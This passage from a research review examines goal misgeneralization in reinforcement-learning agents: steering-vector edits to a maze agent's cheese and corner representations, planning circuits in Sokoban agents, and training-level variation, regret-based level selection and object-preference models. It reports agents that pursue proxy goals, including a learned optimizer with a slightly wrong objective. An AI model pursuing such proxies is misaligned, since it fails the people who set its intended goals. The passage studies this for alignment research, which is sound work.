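The part in brackets is the cheese vector. With $\alpha = -1$, the edit has the same effect as removing the cheese when the mouse is on its starting square. This may not hold on other squares, because the mouse's position also affects the activations. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding it had no effect.

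Peli Grietzer, one of the group, suggested that subtracting the vector stops the later layers from detecting the cheese. Adding it would then do nothing, because a stronger signal changes little when the network already detects the cheese. If this is right, a vector from one maze should work in another only when the cheese is in about the same place, and the group found that it did transfer when the two locations were within about two squares of each other. Subtracting the vector had exactly the same effect as erasing the cheese from the image in some mazes, but not in others.

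Turner used the same method to look for something that draws the mouse to the top-right corner. To compute the top-right vector, Turner ran the network on a maze and on a copy with a corridor leading to the extreme top-right square, with the mouse at the start and the cheese unchanged, then subtracted the original maze's activations from the copy's. The formula in the main text of Mini and colleagues' paper reverses the order of subtraction, but the paper's appendix gives the same order as Turner.

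Across 100 mazes, adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner at decision squares. In the maze from seed 0, the mouse normally settles in a dead end on the right, but with the vector added it went to the extreme top right. The effect was usually smaller in small mazes and absent in the one from seed 1. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, which suggests that the network handles the two attractions at least partly separately.

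These results don't establish that the vector marks a place, because a general push up and to the right could also take the mouse to the corner. Turner found some evidence on this by trying a vector from one maze in another. The vector from seed 0 took the mouse to the corner in the seed 2 maze. In the seed 28 maze, the mouse didn't quite reach the corner and seemed to go up and then right, as it might under a directional push.

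But when Turner took a vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one, the mouse went to the middle. If the vector only pushed the mouse up and to the right, the mouse would not have stopped there. The game pads small mazes to fill the image, so the top-right corner of a small maze presumably lies closer to the middle of the image, and a vector marking that spot would draw the mouse there. These are single examples, but a vector that marks a place explains this last one better than a vector that gives a direction.

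Subtracting the top-right vector didn't make the mouse any less likely to go to the corner, and Turner wrote, "I wish I knew why." This may be because the vector contains only the signal that the extra corridor adds. In a maze without that corridor, there would be little of that signal to remove, and subtracting the vector wouldn't affect whatever else attracts the mouse to the corner. Subtracting it in mazes that already have a path to the extreme corner would test this explanation.

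Turner also tried the cheese vector on other networks in the series of 15. It worked on those that sometimes went out of their way for cheese, although the result for the 2×2 network was ambiguous. It made no difference to the fixed-corner agent because cheese never affected its decisions.

### Direction signals near the output

Betley analyzed the same 5×5 network using two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese began with a move up in one and a move right in the other. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 added up to 36.7 in the first maze and 1.9 in the second. When Betley rotated the mazes, the total was high only if the route to the cheese led up. Channel 73 behaved the same way for "right", and other channels seemed to correspond to "left" and "down".

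Betley then looked at decision squares in 25×25 mazes where one of these channels was strongly active. The results for channel 73 were as follows.

| Where the cheese was | "Right" led to the cheese | "Right" led to the corner | Mouse went right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right 5×5 region | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 67% | 98% |

The mouse followed the signal just as often in the unfamiliar mazes, but the signal now usually pointed along the path to the corner. Channel 121 showed the same pattern, and the mouse went up in about 95% of the unfamiliar mazes where the channel was strongly active. The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese when it's in the training region, and Betley didn't control for this.

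To test whether channel 121 causes the moves, Betley set it to zero in 1,000 15×15 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes with the channel set to zero, compared with 40% with it intact. It succeeded only with the channel set to zero in 15.7% of all the mazes, and only with it intact in 3.5%. The mouse moves partly at random, so some of these differences would have occurred anyway, but chance would not make gains more than four times as common as losses.

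The "go up" channel differs from a standing preference for "up" because its signal depends on the wider maze layout. A blind bias would produce the same signal in every maze, and an obstacle-aware bias would produce a signal that depended only on the adjacent walls. Betley also put the mouse on random squares from which it could move up. The signal was high mostly where going up led to the cheese, and much less often where up was open but didn't lead there.

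Any network that plays this game has to end with direction signals, because its outputs are button presses. A target can be present in the rule that produces them. Suppose that for each action $a$ a channel computes

$$c_a(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d(s_a, g) < d(s,g) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_a$ is the square that action $a$ leads to, and $d(s,g)$ is again the number of steps from $s$ to the target $g$. If the final layers choose the action with the highest value, the mouse will take the shortest path to $g$ from anywhere in the maze. Yet someone who looked only at these channels would find "up", "down", "left" and "right", and no target.

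Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a network from the same family at a junction where these explanations predict different moves. Their network had tended to go up when there was no cheese, so they built a maze where the mouse could go up or left, and the path to the top-right corner led left. The mouse went left with a probability of 96%. Under the probabilities assumed for the worked maze, a mouse with an obstacle-aware bias would go left at most 10% of the time. Junctions of this kind best separate a bias from a target, but Trim and Grayston describe only one such maze.

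They also tested whether the mouse goes to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. If so, it should head for the cheese after reaching the corner. When they put the mouse in the corner and the cheese in the bottom left, the probability of moving left, towards the cheese, was below 10%.

Betley hypothesizes that many components each push for a particular move, sometimes towards the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, and that the final layers add up these pushes. The information is widely spread. After Betley set 16 of the most important channels to zero, many of the mouse's preferred moves changed, but it would still have gone to the cheese in the test maze. It remains unexplained how the network turns a location marked halfway through its layers into a direction at the end, and why that direction so often follows the path to the corner.

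### Whether the cheese channels encode a goal

A commenter on the forum post by Mini and colleagues asked why the group treated channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might only encode where the cheese is. In that case, editing the channel would change the agent's information about the maze but not its goals.

Most of the evidence about channel 55 fits this interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the vector works in another maze only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The network's design also supports it. A convolutional layer combines only neighbouring parts of the image, so information spreads a short distance at each layer. Mini and colleagues note that cheese in the top-left corner can affect only nearby activations by the halfway layer. The network can therefore hardly have worked out a complete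 route across a large maze by that point.

Grietzer replied that the cheese channels seem to start different computations, each encouraging the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. For example, editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, whereas editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55. Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the calculation attracts the agent to the cheese, including the part that locates it. Any motivation in a network will consist of simple operations that don't individually look like motivation.

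The commenter is probably right about channel 55 itself, but the objection does little to support the bias reading. A directional bias does not depend on the location of the cheese. When changing that location sends the mouse somewhere else, the later layers must be using it to choose a route, which makes the cheese a navigational target. The edit can show this without affecting a separate "drive".

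A more serious limitation is that the best internal evidence concerns the cheese, while the disputed behaviour is going to the corner. Nobody has identified channels that mark the corner the way channel 55 marks the cheese. The main evidence for an internal corner target is the top-right vector, whose effects vary from maze to maze, and Betley's direction signals.

### Agents with several targets

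More recent experiments have used agents that must choose among several objects. In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks, and then takes a gem. In a network trained on this game, the same channels responded to all of these objects, with a different strength for each, and no object had its own channels.

In a four-armed maze without locks, this agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. When the experimenters added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it went to the green key first in 94%. When they set the activations to zero in the areas covering three of the arms, it always went to the fourth, though the other three were open. Being able to steer the agent by region suggests that the network marks places worth visiting. It also means that looking for one channel per goal, as with the cheese, could miss goals in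 other networks.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a less successful search. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*, and earned rewards for many achievements. The experimenter trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal activity, to predict the agent's next achievement or the next item it would gather. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained only on the game's observations. Using the probes to edit the agent's internal activity didn't redirect the agent.

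The experimenter then retrained copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as killing cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no planning ability that could serve any goal. The failure of the probes is only weak evidence for this, because the observation usually made the best next step obvious. A probe could therefore do well from the observation alone, whether or not the network also represented a goal.

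### Plans in Sokoban agents

The strongest internal evidence of a target in a comparable agent comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Researchers studied a design called DRC, which has a memory and runs its layers several times before each move. Like the maze agent's, its training was "model-free", meaning nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure.

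Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The probes were far more accurate with the network's activity than with the image of the board. Their predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the experimenters made the agent wait five steps before moving, these routes became more accurate, as expected if the network was still planning.

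Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result, and added activity that marked the short route as unused and pointed the agent or the box towards the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with directions from untrained probes.

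| Layer edited | Agent took the long way | Agent, untrained probe | Box took the long way | Box, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This resembles a blocked-route test inside the network, because the agent gave up its usual route and still reached the same result by another. The levels included rotated and reflected versions, so a preference for one direction can't explain the success.

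*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traces how a DRC network builds such plans. Certain channels each correspond to a direction of movement, and a high activation on a square means the agent or a box will move that way from there. The network first activates these channels next to boxes and targets. Its weights then extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two directions are active on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

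The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored contents of the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 channels. Four more channels near the output, one for each direction, pass on the next move, and editing them changed the agent's move as intended 99.7% of the time. These direction signals are like the ones Betley found, but in Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues could trace the calculation back to the squares where the boxes have to go.

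The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective. Its objective differs slightly from the one it was trained on. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the path activations don't get weaker as a path gets longer. The network usually prefers short routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

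The Sokoban results show that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a network that has a target and searches for routes to it, but they don't show that the maze network learned anything similar, since it has no memory and makes only one pass through its layers for each move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built as a ResNet, an image-processing design closer to the maze network's, so planning may not require the DRC design. Tracing the weights from the cheese channels to Betley's direction channels would show whether the maze network extends paths in the same way.

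## How the training levels decide what is learned

If the reward is always in the same place during training, an agent earns nothing extra by tracking it. Several groups have therefore varied the reward's position during training to find out how much variation an agent needs before it pursues the reward itself. CoinRun agents needed much less variation than maze agents.

### Random coins in a few levels

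Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin at a random place in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels and at the end in the rest. They tested every agent on levels where the coin was always at a random place. Randomizing 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often the agents missed the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi wrote that the first 2% reduced the misses by a factor of three.

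This is a large effect for a small incentive. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. The ordinary agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested missed about 41% of randomly placed coins, so getting all of them would have raised its average training reward by at most $0.02 \times 0.41$, or 0.8% of the maximum.

The fall in misses may overstate how well the agents learned to pursue the coin. adamShimi noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of random coins rose, and those episodes don't count as misses. He guessed that a few random coins make the agent attempt something more complicated than going right before it is competent to do so. In the revised paper, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths on the training levels and misses on the test levels, so readers can't add the two rates to work out how often the agent got the coin.

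In this experiment, 2% cut the misses to a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later overstated the result by citing it as evidence that 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization in CoinRun.

### Coins near the end of every level

The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level, rather than how often it moved. In every level, the experimenters chose the coin's horizontal position at random from the last part of the level. For each training run, they kept the version of the network that had earned the most reward. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere in it.

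The CoinRun camera probably helped because it centres the image on the character, so a coin near the end of a level looks much like one in the middle unless the end wall is in view. An agent that learned to go right and take any coin on the screen would therefore do well in both places.

That rule still contains a directional bias, with a short-range target added. Every coin in these tests was to the right of the start, so the bias would have barely hurt the agent's performance. Collecting coins anywhere in the level is good evidence that the agents pursued visible coins, but not that they had lost their bias toward going right. An experimenter could check for the bias by putting a coin on the screen just to the left of the character.

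### Cheese in a larger corner region

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of maze agents, including the 5×5 agent, with the cheese placed at random within a top-right region whose side ranged from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions earned more reward when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The group found it somewhat surprising that agents kept heading for the corner even when this was no longer a perfect proxy.

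In a large training maze, the top-right 5×5 region contains nine rooms and six or seven open corridor squares, so a mouse that stopped on the extreme corner square would have failed about 14 times in 15. But a mouse that ran to the region and then took the nearby cheese would have succeeded every time. Such mazes do not distinguish this combined rule from simply seeking the cheese, so training on more of them would not have discouraged it. The 5×5 agent behaved broadly as the combined rule predicts, since it always found cheese inside the region and found it less often further away.

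Even a 15×15 region leaves out 64% of the squares in a 25×25 maze, but it covers all of every maze up to 15×15, and those make up seven of the 12 possible sizes. Test reward therefore rose partly because some test mazes had become ordinary training mazes, so the rise doesn't purely measure how well the agents coped with cheese in new places.

### Is a direction easier to correct than a place?

In a comment, adamShimi objected that navigating to a corner is more complex than always moving right, and suggested that the gap in complexity between the proxy and the intended goal may be what matters. With a smaller gap, it might take fewer well-chosen examples to correct the agent.

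A simplified model shows why this is plausible. Suppose that training favours rules according to their length, so that a rule taking $K$ bits to describe starts with weight $2^{-K}$. Suppose also that each level separating the two rules favours the intended one by a factor of $r$. The intended rule then catches up with the proxy after

$$N = \frac{K_{\text{intended}} - K_{\text{proxy}}}{\log_2 r}$$

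such levels. With a gap of 20 bits and $r = 2$, it takes 20 levels, and halving the gap halves the number. Real networks don't learn by this formula, but it captures the suggestion.

"Always move right" is about as simple as a rule can be, so the gap should be large in CoinRun and smaller in the maze, and CoinRun agents should need more correction. The commenter also noted that CoinRun seemed to show the opposite, since so few examples had been enough. The region-size experiment, which the group later added to its paper, also looks like evidence against the suggestion because the maze agents were slow to change.

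But the experiments differ in too many ways to settle the matter.

| | CoinRun, Koch and colleagues | CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* | Maze, Langosco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the reward appeared in training | Anywhere, in a few levels | Near the end, in every level | Near the corner, in every maze |
| Measure | How often the agent missed the coin and reached the end | Average reward | Average reward |
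| What the image shows | The area around the character | The area around the character | The whole maze |
| Memory | No | Yes | No |
| Result | 2% of levels greatly reduced misses | The last 20% of the level was enough | Location mattered until the region was quite large |

The two experiments that kept the reward near its usual place match most closely, but the camera could still explain the difference between them. Cheese at the bottom left of a maze appears in a part of the image where the network may never have seen cheese in training, while a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level appears close to the character, where coins have always appeared.

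How easily an agent can be corrected may also depend on how much training must change its existing rule. A CoinRun agent can keep its habit of going right and add a reaction to nearby coins, whereas a maze agent has to replace a fixed destination with one that changes from maze to maze. On this account, CoinRun agents should be easier to correct even though their proxy is simpler. A fair test would use one game and one measure, train some agents to go in a fixed direction and others to go to a fixed place, and then give both groups the same share of corrective levels.

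### What minimax regret guarantees

The most detailed work on how many corrective levels an agent needs is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, from July 2025. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two ways of choosing training levels. Ordinary training draws them from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average return. Their alternative concentrates on levels where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return and the return the agent gets:

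$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that following the proxy fails to maximize return on the true goal in a share $\alpha$ of training levels. A policy that always follows the proxy loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Real training stops at a policy whose average return is within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, the proxy-following policy is within that margin, so training may stop there. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome, which depends on inductive biases.

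The second theorem concerns a policy trained against an adversary that searches for the mix of levels on which the policy has the most regret. If the policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mix of levels. This is because a policy that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix.

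The guarantee is weaker in a game like CoinRun, where the image shows only part of the level. Some regret may then be unavoidable, and the theorem needs an extra term to allow for it.

Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not work, because the adversary could pick mazes that no mouse can solve. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the stored levels in most runs, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner. An unsolvable maze has zero regret, because no policy could do better on it.

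### The grid-world experiments

The group tested both approaches in three tasks on its randomly walled grids. Each grid has 13×13 squares inside a border, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually at the top left, but in the other levels its position is random. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually shares a square with a dish, but in the other levels the two are placed independently. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce but plentiful in the other levels.

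The experiments compared ordinary randomized training with two methods that keep a store of 4,096 high-regret levels. Prioritized level replay stores levels from the usual generator and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes altered copies of stored levels. In the main experiments, it could change the walls or the mouse's starting position but couldn't move the cheese, so it could make new versions of a maze with the cheese outside the corner only if the generator had already produced one.

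Both methods need an estimate of regret. A practical estimate is the best return any version of the agent has achieved on a level minus the current average return. The experimenters also used the exact maximum return, computed by solving each level with a shortest-path algorithm.

| Task | Ordinary randomized training | Regret-based selection |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Needed about 10% corrective levels | All versions succeeded with 1%, and some with less |
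| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeded with 1% | Succeeded with less than ordinary training needed |
| Keys and Chests | Needed about 10% | ACCEL succeeded with the exact maximum, but did worse than ordinary training with the practical estimate |

With the exact maximum, ACCEL succeeded in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Ordinary training samples about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps, so a 1% share includes roughly 16,000 off-corner mazes, yet the mouse still learned to go to the corner. At 0.001%, the generator would have supplied ACCEL with only about 16 off-corner mazes, but ACCEL could find these, copy them with different walls and train on the copies.

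The result for ordinary training is also relevant to the suggestion about simplicity. The variation was of the same kind as in the 2% experiment, with the reward placed anywhere in a small share of levels. The maze agents still needed a share of about 10%, which again suggests that the corner proxy is harder to correct than "move right". But the games and measures differ, and so do the images, because the maze agents received a plain grid of symbols.

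### Where regret-based selection failed

The failure in Keys and Chests came from the practical estimate of regret. If the agent has never done well on a level, its best return so far is low, and the level appears to have little regret even when a better policy would score highly. Chests are rare in the corrective levels of this task, so the agent seldom scored well there by luck. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that level editing made ACCEL worse by giving the biased estimates more influence.

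With no corrective levels, the main versions had nothing to find or copy, and their agents pursued the proxy. ACCEL could prevent this only when the experimenters allowed its edits to move the cheese. The guarantee is therefore of little use to someone who can't generate the relevant levels.

Success also varied with the cheese's position in the maze. For each method, the experimenters tested one trained agent with the cheese in each of 122 positions, keeping the walls and the agent's starting position the same. Better methods and more corrective levels increased the number of positions where the agent found the cheese, but some agents still failed at isolated positions.

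More training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels were corrective, ordinary training gradually overcame the proxy after 200 million steps. When the share was lower, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

The way the image represented objects also affected the results. In the main experiments, the input marked the dish six times and the cheese only once, which biased learning towards the dish. When it marked each once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few corrective levels. The number of examples an agent needs therefore depends partly on how prominent the proxy is in its input, and a comparison of "right" with "the corner" would have to control for prominence.

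### Whether these proxies are directions or places

Neither theorem distinguishes directions from places, since the proxy can be either. In the experiments, however, the dish can be anywhere in the maze, so no fixed direction leads to it. Agents that reliably reach the dish when it is separate from the cheese must therefore have it as a navigational target.

The evidence is weaker for the corner. The agents' high scores for reaching the top-left square are almost no guide to the route they took. With a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that reaches the corner in 12 steps scores 0.99, and one that wanders for 100 steps still scores 0.91. A mouse with an obstacle-aware bias would also have few places to get stuck, because the walls are scattered and only about one interior square in 16 has a wall both above it and to its left.

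For the same reasons, ordinary training with the cheese in the corner puts little pressure on the agent to learn a place rather than a direction. Testing the agent with the cheese in different positions doesn't show which one it has learned, because either kind of agent would find cheese near its path to the corner and miss most of the rest.

A better test could use the experimenters' shortest-path code to pick out mazes where every shortest route to the corner includes moves right or down, then compare the agent's path with the shortest one. Regret-based selection might produce a clearer result on this test than ordinary training. An agent with only a directional bias would have high regret in mazes with large pockets open to the right or below, even with the cheese in its usual corner. If an adversary found those mazes and the agent trained on them, training would penalize the bias, but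 the corner would remain a perfect proxy for the cheese's location.

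## Cases in which the agent pursued the wrong object

In some tests of goal misgeneralization, the proxy is an object that appears in a different place in each level, such as the dish in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments. A directional bias therefore can't explain why an agent keeps reaching it.

It is still unclear what the agent learned. It may find a route to the object, which is the goal reading. It may only follow a homing rule, taking whichever open move reduces its straight-line distance to the object. Homing works in open space but fails where the route first leads away from the object. Alternatively, the agent may be reacting to one visual feature of the object, such as its colour, or pursuing several things at once.

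### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed randomly in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), and the true rate is probably between 82% and 94%. The mazes had the usual long dead ends, which would often have trapped an agent that simply headed straight towards the gem. This agent got stuck only occasionally, so the gem looks like a navigational target.

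Going to the gem was less clearly a mistake. None of the test mazes contained a yellow line, so the training reward doesn't determine which choice was right. The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose assumes a reliable reward signal in levels that separate the two goals. Here someone would first have to decide whether the agent was meant to pursue the colour or the shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran the experiment with the same code and found a flaw in how the game shrinks its 512×512 image to 64×64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking made lines vanish about half the time and gems about 20% of the time, so in many test mazes the agent could see only the gem.

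A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference goes to the only visible object, or to either one at random if it sees both or neither. It would reach the gem in 65% of mazes:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5) = 0.65$$

The observed 89% is still well above this, so the preference for the gem is probably real but weaker than it first appears.

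The training line must often have vanished too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent may also have learned to search for an invisible line, for example by following the left-hand wall, which requires no target. But following a wall depends on the current heading, and this network has no memory, so it could follow a wall only if the image of the mouse showed its heading.

### Colour channels and random seeds

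Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built simpler mazes, all 5×5 and without dead ends, with objects in pure colours. Training took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. A trained agent reached an object in four steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference.

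The first 100 agents all trained on a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred it, while others still preferred the gem.

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red grid, the green grid or both. On a black background, an agent that uses only the red grid can't detect a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem.

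To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. They compared each agent's choice between a red and a green line with its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$), so the colour channel explains much of the apparent preference for colour over shape, but not all of it. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so brightness can't explain why an agent that uses only that channel would prefer the line, and shape must matter too.

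One hundred agents trained on a red line against a black background, so the line appeared only in the red grid. When they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each, although the yellow line looks the same in the red grid as the line they had trained on. This result also remains unexplained, but the yellow line's green component may have repelled some of the agents. Agents from this batch also seemed to avoid green and blue lines, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have perceived these lines as walls.

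The seed therefore changed which object an agent pursued. The objects were in random places and most of the agents still reached one quickly, so the seed didn't turn object-seekers into agents with a directional bias. But the maze had no dead ends, so these results can't show whether the agents were finding a route or just homing in on an object. Some agents reached the objects in about 38 steps even when both were invisible, so they must have learned an efficient way to search without a visible target.

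### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted the earlier version of Keys and Chests from Heist. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

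Collecting every key was a good rule in training, where each key would open a chest. In the test levels, the delay from extra trips reduced the reward only slightly, since opening a chest 50 steps late loses only about 5% of its value. But the average reward was much lower than in training. If the agent could open the same number of chests in both kinds of level, most of the loss must have come from chests it never opened.

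One cause was the inventory display, which shows the agent's unused keys in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these pictures of keys and left the remaining chests closed. Chests were plentiful in training, so unused keys were probably rarely displayed for long.

The agent collected keys from all over the maze, so the keys were navigational targets, although someone who watched only the end of such an episode might think the agent had a bias towards the top right. The attraction to the display suggests that the agent identified keys by their appearance and didn't distinguish those it could collect from those it already had.

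### Preferences among 276 pairs of objects

Brown and Young provide the most systematic evidence on which objects agents choose. They trained agents in 8×8 mazes to reach an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Each square had a 20% chance of being a wall, and the agent and the object started on random squares. Twelve agents each trained on one object. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, which produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all.

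Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes with two objects, taken from a set of 24 that included a new colour and two new shapes. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. An agent with only a directional bias would reach the two objects about equally often, because both were placed at random.

To find out whether an agent's choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as in chess ratings. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the predicted probability that the agent chooses $A$ is

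$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's object pairs correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure excludes near-ties and covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a worthless second object in the maze. An agent's choices among unfamiliar objects therefore mostly fit a single ranking, although nothing in training required this.

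The ranking doesn't show how an agent gets to the object it prefers. With so few walls, homing would often be enough.

Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of what the gem and line maze seemed to show. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, so neither experiment shows that agents in general follow colour or shape.

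Preferences from the first stage also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with one that trained only on the red cross. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

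### Predicting choices from training history

Brown and Young's model of these effects, called latent policy gradients, describes each agent with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. These numbers form a list $w$. The value of an object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $\phi$ marks the object's colour and shape. The matrix $S$ sets how strongly each feature affects learning and how far training on one feature changes the value of another. In a maze with objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability that the agent reaches $a$ first is

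$$\frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1}$$

where the 1 represents reaching neither.

The model simulates an agent's training by adjusting $w$ to make reaching the goal more probable. A term of strength $\tau$ discourages complete certainty, so the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. If the goal has value $v_g$ before a training stage with no other object in the maze, the stage changes $w$ to

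$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^T\phi_g \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi_g$$

The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so a goal's value ends at 1.43, which gives an 81% chance of reaching the goal when it is the only object. The table shows the results of this formula for three training histories, using Brown and Young's fitted numbers.

| Feature | Red diamond only | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross |
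|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.67 | −0.19 | 1.15 |
| Cross | −0.71 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| Diamond | 0.76 | −0.75 | 0.71 |

An agent that has already learned to value red has less to learn about the red cross. The second stage therefore changes its values less, and some of that change goes to red. The value of the cross shape ends at 0.28 instead of 1.63, while the diamond shape loses hardly any value. Adding the values for colour and shape gives 1.86 for the red diamond and 1.43 for the red cross. When this agent reaches one of the two objects, the model predicts that the first one it reaches will be the diamond about 61% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded only the cross.

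The model used the same 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents and correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs. When Brown and Young left out the chance of reaching neither object, accuracy was 79.03%. The lower figure is the fairer one to compare with the 89.73% for Elo scores, because the Elo test also concerned only the choice between the two objects. An agent's other choices therefore predict its preference better than its training history does, but the history is still informative.

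On the same measure, a version of the model that used only the last training stage was right 71.69% of the time, and a version that ignored the order of the stages was right 78.58% of the time. Earlier training clearly matters, but accounting for its order adds little accuracy on average.

Each agent in this study had only one random seed. This is an important limitation because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone could change which object an agent preferred, and a model based only on training history must make the same prediction for every seed. Brown and Young argue that testing many similar training histories partly makes up for this. The model's values summarize choices and need not correspond to anything inside the network, unlike the cheese channels, which experimenters found inside a network and altered.

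### Shields, trees and a misleading partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes three more reinforcement learning agents. In Monster Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included time without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

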